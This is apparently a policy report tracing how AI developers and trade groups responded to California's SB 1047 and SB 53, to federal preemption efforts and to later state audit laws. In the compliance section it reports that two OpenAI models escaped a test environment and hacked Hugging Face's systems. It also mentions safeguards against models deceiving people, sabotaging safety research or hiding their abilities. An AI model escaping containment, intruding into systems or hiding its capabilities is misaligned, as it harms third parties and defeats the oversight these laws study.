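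After Newsom signed the bill, the firm's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, acknowledged that it included "some thoughtful provisions" for start-ups. But he said it missed the mark "by regulating how the technology is developed" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*). He still thought it risked squeezing out start-ups.

The firm's objection to SB 53 is useful evidence about its priorities. Its first objection to SB 1047 was that the bill would cover start-ups. SB 53 largely addressed that complaint, dropped audits and imposed no new liability for catastrophes, yet the firm still objected because the duties fell on developers.

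McCune made a better argument when he told Reuters, as Industry Insider reports, that SB 53's biggest danger was the precedent it set, which could lead to "a patchwork of 50 compliance regimes". Other states could set lower thresholds or require different reports, and a small company would find it harder than Google to keep track of all the rules. If every state instead copied SB 53's thresholds, most start-ups would have no duties anywhere.

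Y Combinator, which had organised the founders' letter against SB 1047, does not appear on the committee's list for SB 53. Wiener said start-ups were less engaged in 2025 because the bill focused on the largest companies. One investor, Omidyar Network, supported SB 53 and sent a representative to the September hearing. EBay's founder set up the firm to fund social causes through grants and investments.

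### What did companies say after Newsom signed it?

Meta's spokesperson Christopher Sgro called the new law "a positive step" towards balanced regulation. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* cites Meta's statement as evidence that other developers "got behind Wiener's effort" this time. This overstates Meta's support, since Meta had not endorsed the bill when doing so could have helped it. Cullinan's comment a week earlier is slightly better evidence, because Newsom could still have vetoed the bill then.

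OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", the part of the law closest to its own request. It did not say whether it liked the requirement to publish a framework. Lehane wrote that OpenAI had "worked to improve" SB 53, but he still preferred a single federal approach over separate state laws.

The reports by POLITICO, KQED and Lima-Strong quote no reaction from Google, Microsoft or xAI. Lima-Strong reports that CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, whose members include some of the AI companies, had called on Newsom to veto the bill. CCIA had earlier asked for amendments.

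### Who signed the EU Code of Practice?

Readers can check these statements against the EU Code, which has some of the same provisions for developers as SB 53. The Code came out in July 2025 and has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies to the most powerful models and, like SB 53, calls for a written plan for managing severe risks.

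Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the copyright provisions. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act.

Neither Google nor Microsoft endorsed SB 53, but their signatures suggest that they did not consider a written safety plan unworkable. xAI's choice is stronger evidence, because it signed the safety chapter, which most resembles California's law, and rejected the others. Meta's refusal is harder to interpret. It may have objected mainly to the copyright rules, but it could have signed only the safety chapter, as xAI did.

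However, signing the Code is a weak form of support for regulation, because the AI Act already binds companies that offer their models in Europe and the Code gives them a convenient way to show that they comply. California did not offer companies a similar choice of how to show compliance.

POLITICO reports that SB 53 makes developers publish their safety plans, while the European rules have them send the plans to the authorities privately. Unlike the EU, California also requires developers to report some deceptive behaviour by models and some crimes that models commit without human oversight. A company could therefore accept the European chapter and still dislike SB 53.

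### Positions on both bills

| Company or group | SB 1047 | SB 53 before signature | SB 53 after signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Support if amended; later judged that its benefits probably outweighed its costs | Endorsed | Welcomed it |
| OpenAI | Opposed | No formal position; asked for a safe harbour from state rules | Welcomed the link to federal rules |
| Meta | Expressed concerns | No formal position; called it a step towards balanced regulation | Called it a positive step |
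| Google | Opposed unless amended | No known statement of its own; TechNet opposed unless amended | No known statement |
| Microsoft | No position; preferred a federal law | No known statement | No known statement |
| xAI | No formal position; Musk backed the bill | No public stance | No known statement |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | No formal position; argued against state rules on AI development | Criticised it |
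| Y Combinator | Opposed | No registered position | No known statement |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Opposed | Opposed unless amended | No known statement |
| TechNet | Opposed | Opposed unless amended | No known statement |
| CCIA | Opposed | Opposed unless amended, then asked for a veto | No known statement |
| Chamber of Progress | Opposed | Opposed and asked for a veto | No known statement |

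## Did the companies that asked for federal rules support federal rules?

By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were asking Congress for binding safety rules on frontier developers. Andreessen Horowitz and some trade groups had campaigned hardest for limits on state laws. Congress had passed neither the safety rules nor the limits by the end of November.

A call for "federal rules" can mean three things. Congress could impose duties on developers and let states add stricter ones, which lawyers call a floor. It could impose duties and also override state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. Or it could preempt state laws without replacing them. A company that mainly fears a catastrophe should be content with a floor. A company that mainly fears conflicting laws needs preemption but can accept federal duties too. Preemption alone suits a company that wants no rules on model development,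 or that trusts Congress to write them later.

### The case for one national standard

A developer can't sensibly train one model for Illinois and another for New York. The strictest state therefore tends to set the rule for the whole country, although only its own residents elect its legislators. The federal government also has resources that no state can match. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists classified intelligence, secure computing facilities and expertise in defending against weapons and cyberattacks.

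In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's global affairs chief, Lehane (2026), argued that frontier risks cross borders and that a national standard would put the United States in the strongest position to build a global one. He also wanted repeatable tests, so that the government and critical infrastructure operators could get new models quickly enough to defend themselves against attackers.

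Investors stress the burden on small companies. a16z's *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* points out that a start-up has to take engineers off its product whenever a new state law requires a change. A large platform can absorb that burden, but a16z thinks a patchwork of state laws has "the power to cripple Little Tech".

The chief economist of CCIA, the trade group that asked Newsom to veto SB 53, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). He also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which states enacted 131.

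These figures are much less persuasive than the arguments above. About $561 billion of the saving is extra tax revenue that the economist expects from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws in general. A law that makes a few developers publish safety plans does little to stop a dentist or a bank from adopting AI, so most of the supposed saving would have to come from displacing other laws. The start-up argument also applies mainly to other laws, since SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

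### Did New York create a patchwork?

After Newsom signed SB 53, Andreessen Horowitz warned that it could lead to 50 different sets of rules. New York's own law on frontier developers, the RAISE Act, was an early test of that warning, and Illinois followed with SB 315.

Fear of a patchwork of state rules was one of OpenAI's main reasons for opposing SB 1047, yet its June 2026 blueprint said that the three states' frameworks "share common requirements" and fit international approaches. Lehane said that California had established the basic disclosure rules, New York had shown that another state could adopt them, and Illinois had added independent verification. He called this "reverse federalism", in which states copy one another until Congress can adopt their common rules nationally.

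In September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) listed the RAISE Act and SB 53 among the laws OpenAI had supported. This overstates the company's support for SB 53, on which it took no formal position before Newsom signed it. But if conflicts between the state laws were causing OpenAI serious trouble, it had good reason to point them out, and it described a consensus instead.

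This doesn't fully answer the complaint. Lehane still warned of "policy creep", in which each legislature adds provisions to win votes, and he did not want states to conduct highly technical reviews or manage national security risks. Complying with 20 laws would also be much harder than complying with three similar ones. So far, though, the frontier laws have mostly built on one another, and a developer that meets the strictest version of a shared duty will usually meet the others too.

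### The attempts to preempt state law without federal duties

OpenAI's first federal proposal of 2025 asked for very little regulation. Insurance Journal (2025) reported in March that the company wanted the government to protect developers from liability and from state rules on frontier model security if they voluntarily let the US AI Safety Institute review their models. Lehane said part of the incentive should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff".

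Under this plan, developers would have received some federal scrutiny, but only if they chose to. In effect, OpenAI was asking for preemption in return for voluntary tests, seven months after it had opposed SB 1047 by arguing that frontier safety was the federal government's job.

Republicans in Congress then tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws through their 2025 budget bill. The American Innovators Network, whose partners include Andreessen Horowitz, supported a pause. In *AIN Calls on Senators to Support Pause on State AI Regulation*, the network promised to mobilise supporters in all 50 states to contact their senators. It described the pause as temporary and offered to help state lawmakers write model legislation in the meantime.

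Anthropic opposed the moratorium (Semafor, *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill*). Amodei proposed a federal transparency standard instead. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he suggested that states could pass narrow disclosure rules in the meantime, which a national standard could later replace. He later said that Anthropic preferred a uniform federal approach to a patchwork of state laws, but objected that the moratorium offered no federal alternative.

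The Senate removed the moratorium on state AI rules by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. The moratorium was the year's clearest test of whether companies wanted federal rules or only wanted to avoid state rules. Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz had both called for national standards, but they took opposite sides on it.

President Trump tried again by executive order. In November he declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). His order of 11 December told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and barred states with "onerous" ones from part of a federal broadband fund. The order put pressure on states but set no federal standard for developers. It also couldn't repeal state laws, so the task force would have to persuade judges that a law was invalid.

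Soon afterwards, Andreessen Horowitz published its own plan for Congress. *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* rejected the choice between innovation and safety and said a federal law should protect people from AI-related harms. The firm had already argued that Congress should take charge of laws on the "design, construction, and performance" of models, but that left open how much Congress should regulate development. Since the firm had objected to SB 1047 and SB 53 for regulating development, it would presumably have objected to a federal law with the same duties.

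CCIA has also fought individual state laws. In May 2026 it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it. When the White House published recommendations in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard", CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, welcomed their urgency. He also warned that an overly restrictive approach might invite legal challenge, so CCIA evidently wanted a single set of rules only if they were light.

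### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for in 2026

OpenAI had changed its position considerably by 2 June 2026. In its blueprint, the company asked Congress to require safety frameworks, risk evaluations, incident reports, security for unreleased models, whistleblower protection and, for large developers, an annual independent audit. California legislators had removed a similar audit requirement from SB 53 nine months earlier to satisfy opponents.

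The blueprint would also require a federal evaluation of the most capable models before public release. CAISI, the former AI Safety Institute, would test the models and recommend safeguards, but could not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and explain what it had done about them. In March 2025 OpenAI had wanted liability protection for companies that volunteered for tests, but it now wrote that the law should not provide "blanket safe harbors from responsibility".

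In return, Congress would preempt state laws on the same frontier risks. OpenAI was therefore asking for both binding duties and preemption, which is close to what it had seemed to want in 2024.

The timing could still leave a gap between preemption and working federal tests. The evaluations would become compulsory only when CAISI had enough expertise, and a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed the deadline. If CAISI were underfunded, the requirement would be nearly optional. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* criticises the blueprint for specifying preemption far more fully than the tests, thresholds and assessors on which the system depends. OpenAI wrote that preemption should come with the federal framework "in place", which could mean either that Congress had passed it or that it was working. If passage were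 enough, states would be unable to strengthen their laws while the federal government was still hiring testers.

Anthropic (2026) published a stricter proposal eight days later. It would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, if the developer had more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Independent evaluators would examine the models and publish their own view of the risks.

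Anthropic also thought there should eventually be a way to "block or deter" the release of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. Its options included fines and bans on further releases. To prevent abuse, an agency might have to go to court, or act only on listed violations rather than its own judgment of the danger.

Anthropic had wanted much lighter enforcement from California in 2024, although Amodei had conceded that detailed rules might make sense within a few years. In the essay accompanying the framework, Amodei worried that the government's first steps were "at least a year out of step" with AI's progress.

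Anthropic's conditions for preemption are so demanding that they come close to a refusal. It says Congress should not displace state law unless the federal regime matches or exceeds the strongest measures in Anthropic's proposal. Even then, preemption would cover only specific functions such as testing, and obeying federal law would not give a company immunity under state law. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), these ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. Anthropic could therefore expect states to keep their powers for some time.

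Both companies have an interest in the rules they propose. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* noted that a well-resourced laboratory already does everything on OpenAI's September list of requests, while a smaller company would have to build a department to comply. That would be a serious problem in a law covering every developer, but less so if the duties begin at $1 billion of annual research spending, because a company that size can afford a compliance department.

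### Who supported the bills in Congress?

Companies' responses to the federal bills of 2026 are a better test of their support for federal rules than their earlier requests, because a company can always ask for a law that nobody has drafted. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It combines duties on frontier developers with a three-year preemption clause, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework on frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more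 harm than good.

OpenAI was more positive. Lehane called the draft a productive step and said many of its provisions were "worthy of support", but he did not endorse it.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a new version with a narrower preemption clause, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) borrows much of SB 53, including its definition of catastrophic risk, but is stricter in several ways. Federal officials would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, whereas SB 53 lets each developer choose its own standards. Developers would also have to report the theft of a model's parameters even if nobody had been hurt.

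The largest developers would also need a licensed outside organisation to judge whether their precautions were adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Each violation of these assessment rules could cost up to $1 million, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately.

| Subject | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
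|---|---|---|---|
| Main size test | Large developers of the most capable models; no figures | 10^25 operations, plus $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual AI research spending | 10^26 operations, plus $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Outside checks | Annual audit; federal evaluation before release once CAISI is ready | Regular review by an independent evaluator | Annual audit; licensed assessors for the very largest developers |
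| Power to stop a model | None | Several options, including bans on further releases | The Commerce Secretary can suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| State laws | Preempted on the same frontier risks | Preempted only if federal law is at least as strict as this proposal | No "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, audits or incident reporting |

The companies did not rush to support the federal bill. Five days after the bill was introduced, *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, quoted praise from nine organisations, mostly think tanks and AI safety groups. Neither CCIA nor any AI developer was among them. One was Encode, a sponsor of SB 1047. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, called the federal bill a step in the right direction. TechNet said the country needed a federal framework for evaluating national security risks, but used the phrase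 "constructive starting point" only for the June draft, which had broader preemption.

OpenAI acted first among the large developers. On 15 September, CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that the company supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, including its requirement for independent audits. CBS called this the first time OpenAI had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment. A week earlier, OpenAI had emailed congressional offices urging them to pass safety legislation, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. OpenAI could still oppose the rest of the bill, but this is more support than it gave SB 1047 or, before the vote, SB 53.

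Trahan then made the bill a harder test of industry support by adding "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stay in force. She published a summary of the revised version on 19 November, but Broadband Breakfast reported ten days later that she had not released the full text and that it was still unclear whether CCIA would accept a floor.

A federal floor would give companies the national duties and federal expertise that many of them had asked for, but it would not free them from stricter state laws. Anthropic's proposal is compatible with a floor. OpenAI would have to choose between its request for preemption and its September statement that, with stakes this high, the perfect should not be the enemy of the good. An investor concerned mainly about the number of state laws would gain almost nothing.

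A draft Senate bill would test OpenAI in a different way. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report on talks led by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. The negotiators were considering a duty of care that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. They were also considering letting the government block unsafe models, with developers able to challenge a decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

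The duty of care closely resembles the central duty of SB 1047. The blocking power goes further than that bill, because California's board could not have stopped a release. OpenAI would get the preemption it wanted, but would also be subject to the power it had ruled out in its June blueprint. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September and, according to Reuters' sources, had not settled how much power the government would have.

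### When Washington acted without a law

While Congress was debating, a Trump administration executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes that, by its express terms, the order does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing". OpenAI called the order an important step forward. Amodei wanted it to make testing compulsory.

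On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). The models returned on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5.

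Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary". A report from Amazon that someone could get around the model's safeguards apparently prompted it, and the department had no formal test or agreed threshold for what made a model too dangerous. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that export law was a strained legal basis for the decision, partly because the administration had rescinded the rule that would have created a control category for model weights.

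Two days before the order, Anthropic had proposed that any agency able to block models should treat developers consistently, act on evaluation results and face fast court review. The department's action had little in common with that proposal, so it is unfair to say that Anthropic got the federal control it had asked for.

OpenAI came under similar pressure. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June the company confirmed it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. In July, Lehane said OpenAI was in constructive discussions with the administration and understood why testing had begun before the framework was ready. But he wrote that "an undefined federal process" would not produce a coherent safety regime any more than a patchwork of state laws would.

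The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as "voluntary" in name only.

These events gave developers a new reason to want a federal statute. In 2024 the alternative to SB 1047 was mostly voluntary commitments, so a company could ask for federal rules with little risk of getting any. By the summer of 2026, an official could use an export law to withdraw a product overnight. A statute with published tests and a right of appeal would protect developers as well as the public. OpenAI's growing support for legislation may be partly due to this, although Lehane attributed it to the recent jump in what models can do.

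### What did political donations support?

The Next Web reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz have personally funded Leading the Future, a super PAC that campaigns against state AI rules and pledged $5 million in Florida's race for governor. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates.

This fits everything Andreessen Horowitz had said since 2024. It is more awkward for OpenAI, which was endorsing state bills while its president, Brockman, helped to fund a campaign against state rules with his own money. The Next Web suggests that the two positions are consistent if the question is which state rules to allow, and OpenAI has been selective. But a legislator deciding whether to vote for a frontier safety bill may pay more attention to the super PAC than to a blog post by Lehane.

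## Have companies kept to SB 53 and backed further state rules?

Outsiders can't easily tell how well companies have obeyed SB 53, because the most informative reports go to the state in confidence. Within six weeks of the law taking effect, a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI denied this, and no company seems to have paid a penalty under SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic have since backed further state rules, including audit requirements like those that legislators removed from SB 53 in 2025.

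### What did companies promise?

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic had published a framework for complying with it in December, and OpenAI already had its Preparedness Framework, a safety policy it first adopted in 2023.

The companies' existing policies measured danger differently. OpenAI's April 2025 policy classified models by what they could do. A model with "high" capability in an area such as cybersecurity needed adequate safeguards before release, and one with "critical" capability also needed them during development. xAI's August 2025 policy relied more on how a model behaved, with a target that it answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests.

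Suppose a model could explain how to make a nerve agent but nearly always refuses. It could meet xAI's target easily. OpenAI would still have to treat the model as dangerous and decide whether its refusals were a strong enough safeguard. SB 53 allows both approaches, so two companies can obey the law while taking quite different precautions.

### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, made the first prominent accusation of an SB 53 violation, over OpenAI's newly released coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the company's first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging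 safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. It conceded the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests and internal experts had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It also said it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and was relying on proxies.

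The Midas Project rejected this, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, read the documents and thought the wording was unambiguous.

OpenAI's interpretation makes some sense as a safety policy, since a model that can't work alone for long has fewer chances to sabotage anything. But OpenAI clarified this legally binding promise too late, in the safety report that came out with the model, after the company had decided to release it.

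OpenAI could also have avoided the dispute quite easily by revising its framework, which SB 53 allows. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". An ambiguous sentence in OpenAI's plan would have mattered less under SB 1047, because that bill would have required the company to take reasonable care regardless of the plan's wording.

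The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would not confirm or deny any investigation. It does not seem to have since announced a decision on the complaint.

There is also some evidence that OpenAI has kept a demanding promise. In August 2026 the company said that its unreleased model Astra had reached a critical threshold for carrying out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. It paused some internal work on Astra until it could put stronger security controls in place. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI had promised safeguards during development for models this capable, and SB 53 has since made such promises enforceable.

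### How many incidents have companies reported?

No figures on developers' reports under SB 53 seem to be public. Developers send incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a confidential portal (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). The law exempts both kinds of report, along with whistleblower reports, from California's Public Records Act (Counsel Stack). The office can share incident reports with the governor and legislators, but CalMatters (2025) pointed out that even those copies may be redacted.

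The law requires the office to produce yearly anonymised summaries of incidents, starting in 2027. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of a security failure could help attackers. But until the first summary appears, the public can't tell whether companies have reported many incidents, had none that met the law's definition, or failed to report some.

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. The definition in SB 53 did not cover the incident, and Wiener called that a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

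The likely reason is that most of SB 53's incident categories require injury or catastrophic damage, which this kind of intrusion rarely causes. Under SB 1047's broader definition, OpenAI would at least have had to consider whether it was required to report the intrusion to the Attorney General.

SB 1047 would not necessarily have prevented the intrusion. Its security rules focused mainly on protecting models from attackers rather than containing the models themselves, and it let developers use a model for evaluation before they had finished assessing its risks.

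### The Attorney General's lawsuit against OpenAI

In August, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident. His office served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His office was also monitoring whether the industry as a whole was obeying California law. The next day Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026).

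On 15 November Bonta sued OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

The first part of this accusation resembles SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But California's general consumer protection law also bans deceiving the public, so a win for the state would not necessarily show that SB 53 works. The second part is closer to SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, which SB 53 left out.

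### What did OpenAI ask for in August 2026?

On 21 August, about a month after the incident, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

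This was a large change from August 2025, when Lehane asked Newsom for a safe harbour from state rules. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law that OpenAI had opposed, although the company never took a formal position against the bill.

OpenAI's new requests were also closer to SB 1047, which required security measures before training, than to SB 53. OpenAI was now asking California for more regulation of model development, which Andreessen Horowitz had objected to in both bills.

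OpenAI knew how demanding this would be, as it said its own new safeguards had taken "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that has already taken a precaution loses little if the law requires it, and may gain if its rivals have to take it too. Still, OpenAI named particular duties that would apply to itself.

But it came very late. The legislature finished its work for the year at the end of August and does not seem to have changed SB 53 in response.

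### The bills that OpenAI endorsed in September

On 9 September OpenAI announced support for four California bills. SB 1119 was a child-safety bill about companion chatbots, and the other three concerned AI assessments, AI auditors and biological threats.

| Bill | What it does | Who has new duties | Newsom's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Sets criteria for designating "independent verification organisations" that assess AI systems | The state, and organisations that want the designation | Signed on 9 September |
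| AB 1405 | Creates a state registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and bars anyone else from doing the audits it covers from then on | The state and AI auditors | Signed on 9 September |
| AB 1864 | Makes gene synthesis companies follow safety guidelines, verify their customers and check what genetic material they send out | Gene synthesis companies | Signed on 30 September |

None of these three bills puts a new safety duty on frontier model developers. SB 813 and AB 1405 set rules for the people who check AI systems, but do not require developers to hire them. The investment firm Omidyar Network, which supported both bills, described them as a voluntary framework, which is more accurate than the phrase "new audit requirements" in StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

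AB 1864 regulates companies that make genetic material rather than AI developers. The summary in the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes it this way, although the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* calls it a rule for AI models. Someone who used a model to design a virus might still need such a company to produce the DNA, so checking orders is a useful second safeguard. Representatives Lofgren and Eshoo suggested something similar when they opposed SB 1047. OpenAI could support the bill with almost no burden on itself.

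The timing also weakens OpenAI's endorsement as evidence. Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* reports that OpenAI announced its support only hours before Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. Anthropic had endorsed both in August. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) shows that SB 813 had already passed the Assembly by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August, with no votes against it in the Senate. OpenAI backed AB 1864 three weeks before the signature, when its support could still have made some difference.

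### Who opposed the auditing bills?

The summer version of SB 813 was more ambitious. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a new seven-member commission that would have written two sets of standards, one for checking whether an AI system obeyed state law and one for systems that went well beyond the legal minimum. Only specially designated auditors, called independent verification organisations, would have applied the second set. A developer would not have been liable merely for failing to meet a standard.

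Fathom, a non-profit organisation that promotes independent verification, sponsored the bill. Encode supported it on condition that the governor did not control nearly all the appointments, and the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to give legislative leaders two seats. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless amended. It argued that no seven people could know enough to set standards for medicine, banking, transport and every other field that uses AI, whereas established standards bodies bring together thousands of experts. It also asked whether the commission would have to follow the state's usual rulemaking procedures.

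These concerns were reasonable, and the committee's staff suggested addressing them with more employees, expert working groups and the normal rule-making process. Legislators amended SB 813 four more times before passing it, and the bill's final title mentions verification organisations but not a commission.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, still opposed both auditing bills. It argued that California would be creating its own system while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

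### Have companies accepted the audits cut from SB 53?

SB 53 would have required annual audits of whether large developers were following their own safety plans, but legislators removed that requirement in September 2025. The committee's staff found that legislators had also removed audit requirements from a bill on bias in health care and a law on companion chatbots. By July 2026, California had not enacted any requirement for independent AI audits.

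In a letter opposing an earlier version of AB 1405, the California Chamber, TechNet, TechCA and CCIA called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent". They wanted auditors to have recognised credentials, clear standards, a duty of confidentiality and consequences for misconduct. Staff concluded that the main obstacle to audits was the lack of a system for deciding who could do them and how, not a lack of interest.

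SB 813 and AB 1405 were attempts to build that system, and some trade associations opposed them anyway. Their positions are consistent, because a group can want professional standards for auditors without wanting California to write them. But in practice, this approach would postpone audits until someone else wrote the standards. SB 53's audits would not have begun until 2030, so legislators had already allowed more than four years for standards to develop.

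OpenAI and Anthropic have supported further state rules more than the associations have. Both publicly supported Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. It requires large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls. The developer must publish a summary.

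OpenAI also backed independent audits in a use-based California bill. *Senate Bill 1119* (2026), its 28 August letter to Newsom, lists them among the "key provisions" the company supported for chatbots used by children.

The Illinois audit requirement is very similar to the one California removed from SB 53 and covers much the same companies, so removing it may only have delayed the audits. But these audits mainly check whether a company does what it promised, so a developer with a weak framework could pass every year. SB 1047's auditors would also have had to consider whether the developer was taking reasonable care.

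### Did Meta, Google, xAI and Andreessen Horowitz move too?

The other companies show much less sign of a change. StateScoop, Xinhua and Gizmodo mention no endorsement from Meta, Google, xAI or Andreessen Horowitz in their reports on SB 813 and AB 1405. This is weak evidence of the companies' positions, especially because the bills put no duties on developers. Google may again have left the matter to TechNet, which had opposed AB 1405. Andreessen Horowitz's founders were meanwhile funding a campaign against state AI rules.

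xAI went to court over a different disclosure law. In late December 2025 it sued California to block AB 2013, the training-data law that Newsom had signed in 2024. xAI argued that the law would force it to give away trade secrets and violated its right to free speech. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued.

The lawsuit is fairly consistent with Musk's support for SB 1047, even though that bill would have put far heavier burdens on xAI. Musk supported the bill because he thought AI could endanger the public, and a list of training data does little to prevent a catastrophe. SB 1047 also let developers redact trade secrets from their published safety plans. xAI had made a similar distinction in Europe when it signed only the safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice. But the lawsuit suggests that xAI will resist a disclosure rule if it thinks the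 information would help competitors.

### Newsom's proposals of November 2026

In September 2026 Newsom went considerably further than he had in 2025 and ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes this as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. In the same order, he told agencies to speed up work on SB 813 and AB 1405.

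The resulting report came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it recommends that:

- the state, not the companies, set minimum safety standards;
- independent organisations test and verify models throughout training, development and deployment;
- companies report more kinds of incident and have verified plans for shutting down their models;
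- the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
- the state be able to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

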